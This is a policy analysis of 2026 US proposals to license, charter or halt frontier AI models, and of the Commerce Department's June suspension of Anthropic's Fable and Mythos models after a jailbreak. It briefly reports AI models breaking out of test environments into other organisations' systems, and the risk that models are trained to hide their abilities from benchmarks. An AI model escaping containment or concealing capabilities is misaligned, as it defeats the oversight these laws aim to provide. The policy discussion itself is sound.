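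ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, proposes three tiers of control that start at 10^25 floating-point operations of training. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned a starting point ten times higher, 10^26. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. The lower threshold therefore covers many more developers, including some well behind the leaders. Both thresholds become outdated as developers learn to get the same capability from less computation.

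Other drafts set their thresholds in money, which protects small companies more directly. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and an operator offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Under a strict reading, a new model would be exempt for its first year on sale because it would have earned nothing the year before. The department might avoid this by treating successive models as one system, but otherwise the exemption would include whichever model was most capable at the time.

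### Testing at the Department of Energy

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would draft a plan for permanent oversight in the meantime.

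The bill is weaker than a licence because it penalises a developer for refusing to take part, not for failing the tests. A company could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release its model, unless another law prohibited the release.

The Department of Energy has relevant expertise, since its laboratories run some of the world's fastest computers and already handle nuclear secrets. But it also promotes AI. In November 2025 President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a programme to build an AI platform for scientific research, and leading developers have signed up as partners. The department's test results could therefore embarrass companies on which its programme relies. Its private rewriting of its reactor safety rules does not prove that it would bias an AI evaluation, but Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission because the commission both promoted and regulated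 nuclear power.

### The National AI Charter Act

On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, published a plan for a National AI Charter Act, the only prominent proposal with a fixed term and renewal. It is a legislative framework, not an introduced bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes, although both Jayapal and Common Dreams have called it a bill.

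*Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), a release from the Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, describes a framework under which every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States. The system would combine charters like those of national banks with the kind of federal testing required for nuclear materials and dangerous weapons. A company worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, which would also supervise compliance and run the federal tests. Charters would need reapproval every ten years.

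The conditions are extensive:

- **Testing.** A high-risk system would have to demonstrate its safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before release. Officials and certified non-profits could go on testing it in use.
- **Shutdown.** Companies would have to maintain an emergency shutdown that federal inspectors could trigger by direct order.
- **Governance.** Boards would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury.
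- **Structure.** A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. It could not run a search engine or social network, or own businesses in sectors such as retail and banking.
- **Data and work.** Companies would need permission to use copyrighted works and would have to pay for them. They could not compel employees to train AI systems designed to replace them.

Jayapal models her proposed charter on a bank's, but bank charters are more permanent. National banks originally received twenty-year charters, but since 1927 their charters have had no end date. Bank charters also come from a regulator and need no vote in Congress. Congress did once charter individual banks, and the results were not encouraging. In 1811 it declined to renew the charter of the First Bank of the United States, by one vote in the House and the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate. In 1832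 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank. Both decisions had more to do with arguments over federal power and bankers' influence than with any review of each bank's conduct.

An AI charter from Congress would presumably be an Act, so it would need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. If charters lapsed when Congress did nothing, 41 senators could end a company's right to operate by withholding their votes. Crown's Melbourne casino also faced cancellation by default, but a regulator had spent two years studying the company. Congress often misses its own budget deadlines, so it would more likely pass one short extension after another, as Queensland did for Star. If charters instead continued until Congress acted, large companies would have little reason to fear renewal. Congress would also have to consider about 30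 renewals a year if 300 companies were worth at least $1 billion.

One advantage of giving the decision to Congress is that the president cannot dismiss senators but can probably dismiss the head of any new authority. The disadvantage is that members of Congress take campaign contributions from the industry and represent the places that depend on it. Jayapal would apply her proposal to Amazon even though its headquarters are in her district. Asked whether Amazon Web Services would have to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, she said it would, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Other members might be less willing to break up a large local employer.

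Charter fees would pay for the new authority, and their effect would depend on how it set them, as with charter schools and offshore inspections. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal bank regulator, is a bad precedent. A Senate investigation later found that it had received 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, a savings bank it regulated, which failed in September 2008. Congress abolished the office in 2010. If AI fees rise with a company's size, a few companies could supply most of the new authority's budget. It would be safer for the authority to charge for hours of scrutiny than for holding a charter.

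Jayapal also proposes a tax on companies and executives that profit from certain uses of personal data. The proceeds, along with civil penalties, would fund payments to the public called AI Bonds. Voters who receive this money may disapprove of a politician who closes the company that contributes most to the payments. The offshore drilling agency had a similar conflict over revenue, though this one would be small if the payments were small.

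A company that breaks the terms can lose its charter, which Common Dreams compares to a corporate death penalty. Jayapal writes in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that companies that don't comply or that endanger the public "would get shut down", and that executives could face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offences. Her office describes the consequences of a violation as mandatory. Mandatory penalties are meant to stop officials from excusing a favoured company, but they may instead make officials reluctant to find a violation, since a finding against a large developer would cut off every business and hospital that uses its models. The inspectors' power to shut down one system is more credible because they can use it without closing the company.

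Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan, arguing that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators have long had to meet public terms. She is right about initial licensing, but the nuclear example is less helpful on renewal because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has never refused to renew a license.

The plan's effect on competition is the hardest part to judge. Separating cloud companies from the models that depend on them would remove an advantage of the largest firms. But a start-up that passed $1 billion in a funding round would need an Act of Congress, while its established rivals would already have charters and lobbyists. The plan also does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast, so a supermarket that adapts a chatbot for its website cannot tell whether it needs a charter.

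### A ten-year charter and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 it found that the median lead on this index had lasted about seven weeks. A ten-year charter lasts about 520 weeks, or 74 leads of that length. This is not a forecast, because the number of changes depends on the average lead, which a few long leads could raise above the median. If the average were twice the median, the lead would change about 37 times during the charter.

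If Congress had granted ten-year charters in late 2016, OpenAI would have received one as a year-old non-profit laboratory. It would have covered the whole period in which OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft, released ChatGPT and became one of the world's most valuable private companies. Anthropic, now a leading rival, was founded in 2021.

The table assumes that important changes arrive at random times and that the average lead lasts 14 weeks.

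| Review | Changes of lead between reviews | Average wait from a change to the next review |
|---|---|---|
| Every ten years | About 37 | 5 years |
| Every year | About 4 | 6 months |
| At each defined event | None, if the event is a model's release | As long as the company takes to report |

An annual review would catch slow deterioration in a developer, such as broken promises on security spending, the loss of safety staff, a shortage of money or mounting complaints. Six months is too long to wait for a decision about a dangerous new model, since the lead would have changed about twice by then. To decide sooner, the authority needs certain events to start a review automatically, such as a training run above a set size, a jump in a dangerous capability, a serious incident or a change of owner.

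The number of reviews looks manageable, but finding experts to do them would be difficult. If five developers each triggered six reviews a year and each review took six weeks, the authority would have three or four in progress at any time.

Reviews triggered by incidents depend on how the law defines an incident and on whether companies report honestly. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days, but only those that happen outside "structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, began inside a test, so the bill apparently would not have required a report. Anthropic has disclosed three cases in which its models got from test environments into the real systems of other organisations, and those might also be exempt. Companies may also delay reporting, as Boeing did with allegations of undue pressure until the FAA made it rewrite its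 manual.

Between the ten-year reviews in Jayapal's plan, individual high-risk systems would need approval before release, and executives would certify compliance every three months. The ten-year review would then mostly concern who owns a company and whether it should be in the business. Nuclear licensing is similar, in that infrequent reviews are acceptable only if inspectors do good work every day in between. A shorter charter, or an annual review that could end the charter, would depend less on the quality of daily inspections.

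### Powers to block a single model

Most other proposals from 2026 would require permission for each model instead of for the company, so a developer refused permission for a new model could still sell its older ones.

In September, Senate Republican leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would test the models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these details from a Reuters report based on accounts from Senate aides and people close to the talks. No bill text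 had been published.

Anthropic's own draft bill would give the government far less discretion. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that officials could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that its developer can no longer control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. These limits would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials. They also suit Anthropic as a seller of models, because a model would stay on sale while the government prepared its case.

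The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September, would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes this as a permit system under which the department's secretary would have complete access to a developer's facilities and could adjust the definition of "advanced". *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) gives the starting threshold as 10^25 operations. Offenders could face dissolution of the company, up to 20 years in prison, or ten-year bans from the industry.

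A department with no duty to promote AI would avoid one conflict of interest. But its officials might be too cautious, as critics say nuclear regulators are, and under this bill they could prolong the pause just by failing to finish their rules.

Two more bills followed in late November and early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They observe that this would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current practice, which is run through the Commerce Department. Private verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under the rival FRONTIER Act.

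The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft that followed an outline of 19 November, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to oversee the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

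Covering internal use closes the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. The embedded evaluators, whom developers would not choose or pay, resemble the inspectors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at each power plant. But apart from emergency orders, most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, enough time for the lead to change eleven times at one change every seven weeks.

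### What the tests can prove

All these plans rely on tests to separate dangerous models from safe ones, and the tests are not yet very good, which matters for the burden of proof. Suppose 5 in every 100 models are dangerous, and a test detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it would stop four dangerous ones and nine or ten safe ones, and let one dangerous model through.

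A model that failed this test would have about a 30% chance of being dangerous. That is ample reason to refuse a license under a licensing law, where the developer has to show that its model is safe, but it might not persuade a judge under Anthropic's draft. Arguments about who carries the burden of proof are therefore partly arguments about whether it is worse to stop a safe model or release a dangerous one. Stopping two safe models for each dangerous one is reasonable if releasing a dangerous model could kill thousands of people, but much less so if the likely harm is a few million dollars' worth of fraud.

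Testing is itself risky. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models all began in test environments. A government laboratory that invites developers to prove their models safe would have to contain systems like those that escaped from some of the companies most experienced in handling them. Weak tests also favour established developers, who have staff to dispute an ambiguous result and income from older products in the meantime.

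### Free speech and due process

A developer that was refused permission would probably challenge the refusal under the First Amendment, since American courts are most suspicious of laws that require approval before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that the censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. A licensing system in which the developer must prove safety would fail that test if releasing a model counts as speech.

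Courts have not settled whether licensing AI models would unlawfully restrain speech. In 1999 a US federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein* that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful restraint on speech, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing and the government then relaxed its rules. Other courts have protected what software expresses but let the government regulate what it does. Refusing a licence because a model is skilled at designing viruses would therefore be easier to defend than refusing one because of the opinions it expresses.

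Jayapal's framework is more open to challenge on this point than the narrower bills. Its provisions include a ban on chatbots that encourage emotional dependence in children or push material about eating disorders. These harms are serious, and the government has more power to protect children than adults, but a company would have a stronger case against a charter condition on the content of conversations than against one on biological weapons. A condition on content would also give a future authority a reason to read the conversations. ABC's experience with the FCC is a warning that officials can use a licence to punish speech they dislike, even when the renewal criteria are fixed.

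Due process is a smaller obstacle. As with other licensed businesses, the government would have to give a licence holder notice and a fair hearing before taking its licence away, except in an emergency. Because this takes time, the emergency powers in the Kill Switch Act and the SAFE draft matter. A law closing one named company would raise a harder problem, because the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. Congress could probably avoid that rule by refusing to pass a new charter, which would leave the company with less protection than it would have under an ordinary regulator.

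### The Commerce Department's other interests

The MONITOR, SAFE and FRONTIER bills and Anthropic's draft all give the main role to the Commerce Department. It already employs the government's AI testers, but its mission also includes helping American companies sell their goods and services.

The Commerce Department's handling of chip exports shows some of the pressure it faces. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the chipmaker sell advanced AI chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD by May 2026. Commerce agents also spent months investigating an Nvidia customer for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department.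 House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions.

A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and nobody has shown that the holdings affected anything. None of the approved chips had shipped by May. But a secretary who can block one developer's model and approve another's exports has a great deal of bargaining power. The staff rules that Blumenthal and Hawley wanted in 2023 would address a family's shares, but not pressure from a president who wants exports to grow. Giving the blocking power to a body outside the department would help only as far as that body could resist the same president.

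### The proposals compared

A dash means the proposal, or published accounts of it, gives no detail on that point. The Kill Switch Act and the Energy Department bill would not create licences in the strict sense.

| Proposal | Who needs permission or faces orders | Main criteria | Term | Grounds for losing permission | Authority and funding | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman (2023) | Developers above a capability threshold | Safety standards, tests, audits | — | Breaking the standards | New agency | — |
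| Blumenthal–Hawley (2023) | Makers of advanced general-purpose or high-risk models | Risk management, testing, data governance, incident reports | — | — | Independent body | Strong rules for staff |
| Smith (2024) | Data centres, trainers and deployers | Separate for each stage | — | — | — | — |
| ControlAI | Developers from 10^25 FLOP, in three tiers | Stricter by tier | — | — | — | — |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Taking part in federal tests | Programme ends after 7 years | Refusing to take part | Department of Energy | — |
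| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Systems above cost and revenue thresholds | Ability to shut down | None | Serious incident | Homeland Security | — |
| Sanders–Casar (September 2026) | Advanced developers, reportedly from 10^25 FLOP | Rules not yet written | — | Violations, superintelligence | New cabinet department | — |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Most advanced models | Duty of care | — | Government judges model unsafe | Undecided | — |
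| National AI Charter Act framework (October 2026) | Every AI company | Testing, governance, separation, data and labour terms | 10 years | Non-compliance or public danger | Congress from $1 billion; fee-funded authority below | Companies must separate; state attorneys general advise |
| Anthropic draft (autumn 2026) | Largest developers | Tests, safety plans, outside evaluation | None | Judge finds severe, near-term risk | Commerce, through a court | — |
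| MONITOR Act (late 2026) | Advanced models | Approval before release | — | — | New regulator in Commerce | — |
| SAFE AI Act draft (late 2026) | Frontier models, including internal use | Government standards | — | Unacceptable danger | Commerce | Government evaluators |

Jayapal's framework is the only one that licenses a company for a fixed term. The others grant permission with no end date or tie it to a model that will be obsolete within a year or two. Of these proposals, only her framework and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework explicitly address regulatory capture. Hers would break up the companies, and Blumenthal–Hawley would set rules for the regulator's staff.

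### Prospects from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. By Lau and colleagues' count, they will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, when the new Congress meets in January. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Even if Democrats were united, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. President Trump's administration has opposed binding safety mandates. Trump might find it harder to object to the MONITOR Act because it resembles what his officials already do, though a president can end a practice more easily than a law.

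Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, charters, liability and taxes, National Law Review reports. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, favours enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, but without licensing companies. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass in the old Congress, and it would still face a presidential veto in the new one.

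Voters may push members of Congress further than this suggests. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Some of that concern was about electricity bills, which an AI licence would not reduce. The SAFE draft and the Kill Switch Act both have Republican sponsors, Celeste Maloy and Moran respectively. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends.

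An emergency power to halt a single dangerous model therefore looks much more likely to become law than a system for licensing companies and reviewing them at fixed intervals. The government could use such a power after an alarming test or a break-in, but nobody would have to decide, on a set date, whether the developer should stay in business.

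## Governments that already decide on AI model releases

No American law requires a developer to get permission before it releases an AI model, but in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to much the same effect. Anthropic had to withdraw two new models for 18 days, and was allowed to release them again after promising the government more access to its work. China assesses chatbots before they launch and can keep them from the public, and the European Union can order a model off the market after its release.

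### An executive order that rules out licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to secure important systems. That spring, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines.

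The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), rejected that idea and gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified benchmark to decide which models had enough cyber capability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would work with officials to choose those partners.

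The order states that nothing in this part authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose model officials held for 50 days could not sue them for breaking the order. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

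Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cited a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times in advance and the government had not objected.

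On the evening of 11 June, Amazon showed officials a report in which its researchers had jailbroken Fable, meaning they had got around its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and, without describing the threat, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

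The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed an individual licence before any foreign national could use either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

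Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department has long sent such letters to block exports to particular foreign buyers, such as those that may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security called the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described any use of export controls on AI models as unprecedented.

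The letter came ten days after the executive order and seven weeks before the voluntary framework was due. Officials had not finished writing the framework's procedure, so Anthropic could not have followed it.

### What Anthropic gave to get the models back

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at a short list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 came back first even though it has fewer safeguards, which makes some sense because the government could vet those organisations but not the general public.

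Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in exchange Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) goes into more detail. The company promised to:

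- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during the tests;
- report significant jailbreaks quickly, and share its threat intelligence before publishing it;
- set aside staff and a large amount of computing power for joint research;
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. The company said the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

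The classifier addressed the problem Amazon had found, but the other promises went much further. Anthropic may have been glad to make some of them, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it made them while the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market. Anthropic's account gives no end date for the promises and no penalty for breaking them. The Miami Herald reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, left the talks to colleagues because he had clashed publicly with the administration. A company seeking a technical decision should not have to choose its negotiators for political reasons.

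The shutdown lasted 18 days, more than a third of the seven weeks for which the leading model typically keeps its lead.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day of the partial easing, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. Altman wrote that the change was "at the request of the US government" and called it bad news, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

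No law or letter required OpenAI to wait, but the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier gave it a strong reason to. If a 12-day delay cost OpenAI $100 million and an 18-day shutdown cost it $600 million, waiting would be cheaper whenever refusing the request raised the chance of a shutdown by more than about 17 percentage points. Broadcasters make a similar calculation when an official who controls their licences objects to a programme.

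At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler made the threat fairly explicit, replying that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, even after several senators wrote to ask about it. Parts of the framework may need to stay secret, because a developer that knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to hide its abilities. But that is a poor reason to withhold the procedure, including who decides, how long they may take and whether a developer can object.

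### The White House accord and Jay Clayton's task force

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams running the controls.

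*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz, gave the timetable after company representatives met officials in early December. The companies are to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026, and they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will then judge whether the companies have kept to the accord. Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a developer that fails an audit would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

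Five days after the signing, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and a senior Pentagon official. The force has to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and other groups. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, it also had 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role.

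Clayton's force mainly aims to promote American AI, and it is not a licensing authority. Trump said it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" and protect the interests of all Americans. Clayton has opposed a pause in AI development. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high". He also argued that being first would help the country deal with the dangers. Being first may help against threats from rival states, but it is less clear that it would help with a model that its own developer cannot control.

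The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

By December, the government's influence over releases still depended on the June order, an unpublished framework and the possibility of another letter from the Commerce Department.

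### Criteria, reasons, time limits and appeal

| | Letter of 12 June | Voluntary framework in the June order |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Risk that foreign military intelligence obtains the model | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | NSA director, on which models count |
| Reasons for the developer | General risk, without evidence | Assessments shared "as appropriate" |
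| Time limit | None | Up to 30 days' access |
| Appeal | Inside Commerce, then narrow grounds in court | None under the order |
| Term and renewal | None | None |

The closest thing to a public criterion is an anonymous official's statement to Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. Most licensing systems would put such a criterion in writing. A developer cannot easily tell whether its next model reaches the level of Mythos, or whether the standard will stay fixed as other companies catch up.

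According to Freifeld's report for Reuters, Lutnick gave Anthropic a general reason, warning of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would obtain the models. He did not explain how this might happen. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had presented evidence of the jailbreak only verbally. By comparison, the Federal Communications Commission sent Disney an eleven-page explanation, though two weeks late.

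The letter also bypassed the review that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to export licence applications. Kessler told Congress that an "is informed" letter did not need their approval. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, the ordinary export rules would have allowed the government up to 90 days to decide, and the lead in AI would probably have changed at least once by then.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The essay also questions whether using a model counts as an export, since users receive answers but not the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its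 export rules. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks that answers useful for cyberattacks could count as controlled technology, but that a ban on all foreign use would be harder to justify. He adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that its members doubted the law already covered it.

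Courts had little chance to settle the question. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review, so a challenger mainly has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so there was probably little left for a judge to order.

There is also nothing to renew. Anthropic and OpenAI have clearance for particular models, but Commerce can send another letter at any time. A developer therefore has less security than the holder of a ten-year licence, and the government has no fixed date on which it must review the developer's conduct.

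### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether his bureau had analysed the models itself, Kessler referred her to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests models for national security dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, and it has no power to stop a release.

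Lutnick gave the renamed centre some tasks that could conflict with its testing. It was to guard American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments and secure American dominance of international AI standards. If the centre found a leading American model unsafe, that finding would help the foreign regulators it was supposed to resist.

CAISI may nonetheless have been a restraining influence in June. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original safeguards as well as the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, they thought better of the original safeguards than Lutnick implied in his letter. But Anthropic does not give the date of the tests, so Lutnick may not have had the results when he acted.

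### The security case and the charge of de facto licensing

The administration's case begins with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, so a way around them might give anyone those abilities. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards that made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's recklessness.

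On this view, the government was right to act before explaining why. An attacker can copy a jailbreak within hours, while writing a public rule takes months, and publishing the evidence might have spread the technique. The controls also ended soon after Anthropic dealt with the problem.

Anthropic replied that the technique had only revealed some software flaws and produced a demonstration of how to exploit one of them. It said every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic had given her the report, but her argument that people who defend computer systems need models to do this kind of work is hard to dismiss.

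The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on the jailbreak, though most of it comes from Anthropic, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. A ban based on nationality is also hard to defend, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign spy. Lutnick probably chose it because export law gave him power over foreigners but no obvious power to order a domestic recall. The ban ended all access only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

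The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, concludes that the administration has in effect created a licensing regime without authority from Congress. It argues that officials now set the standards, choose who gets early access and decide when the public can use a model. It worries most about the choice of early users. It suggests that the administration could use secret rules to treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee, but offers no evidence that anything like this has happened.

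Others besides the president's opponents have made the charge. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said it was troubling for the rule of law that so few facts about the decision were known. A person familiar with the episode told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime".

The charge was literally accurate between 12 and 30 June, because Anthropic could not lawfully serve its foreign users without a licence. For GPT-5.6 it is accurate only in effect, because OpenAI could have ignored the request and taken the risk. The strongest evidence for the charge is Kessler's testimony to Congress, which linked the voluntary procedure to a penalty for avoiding it.

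The two sides are closer on what the law should be. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. Kessler expected more rules on releases, but told the hearing he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

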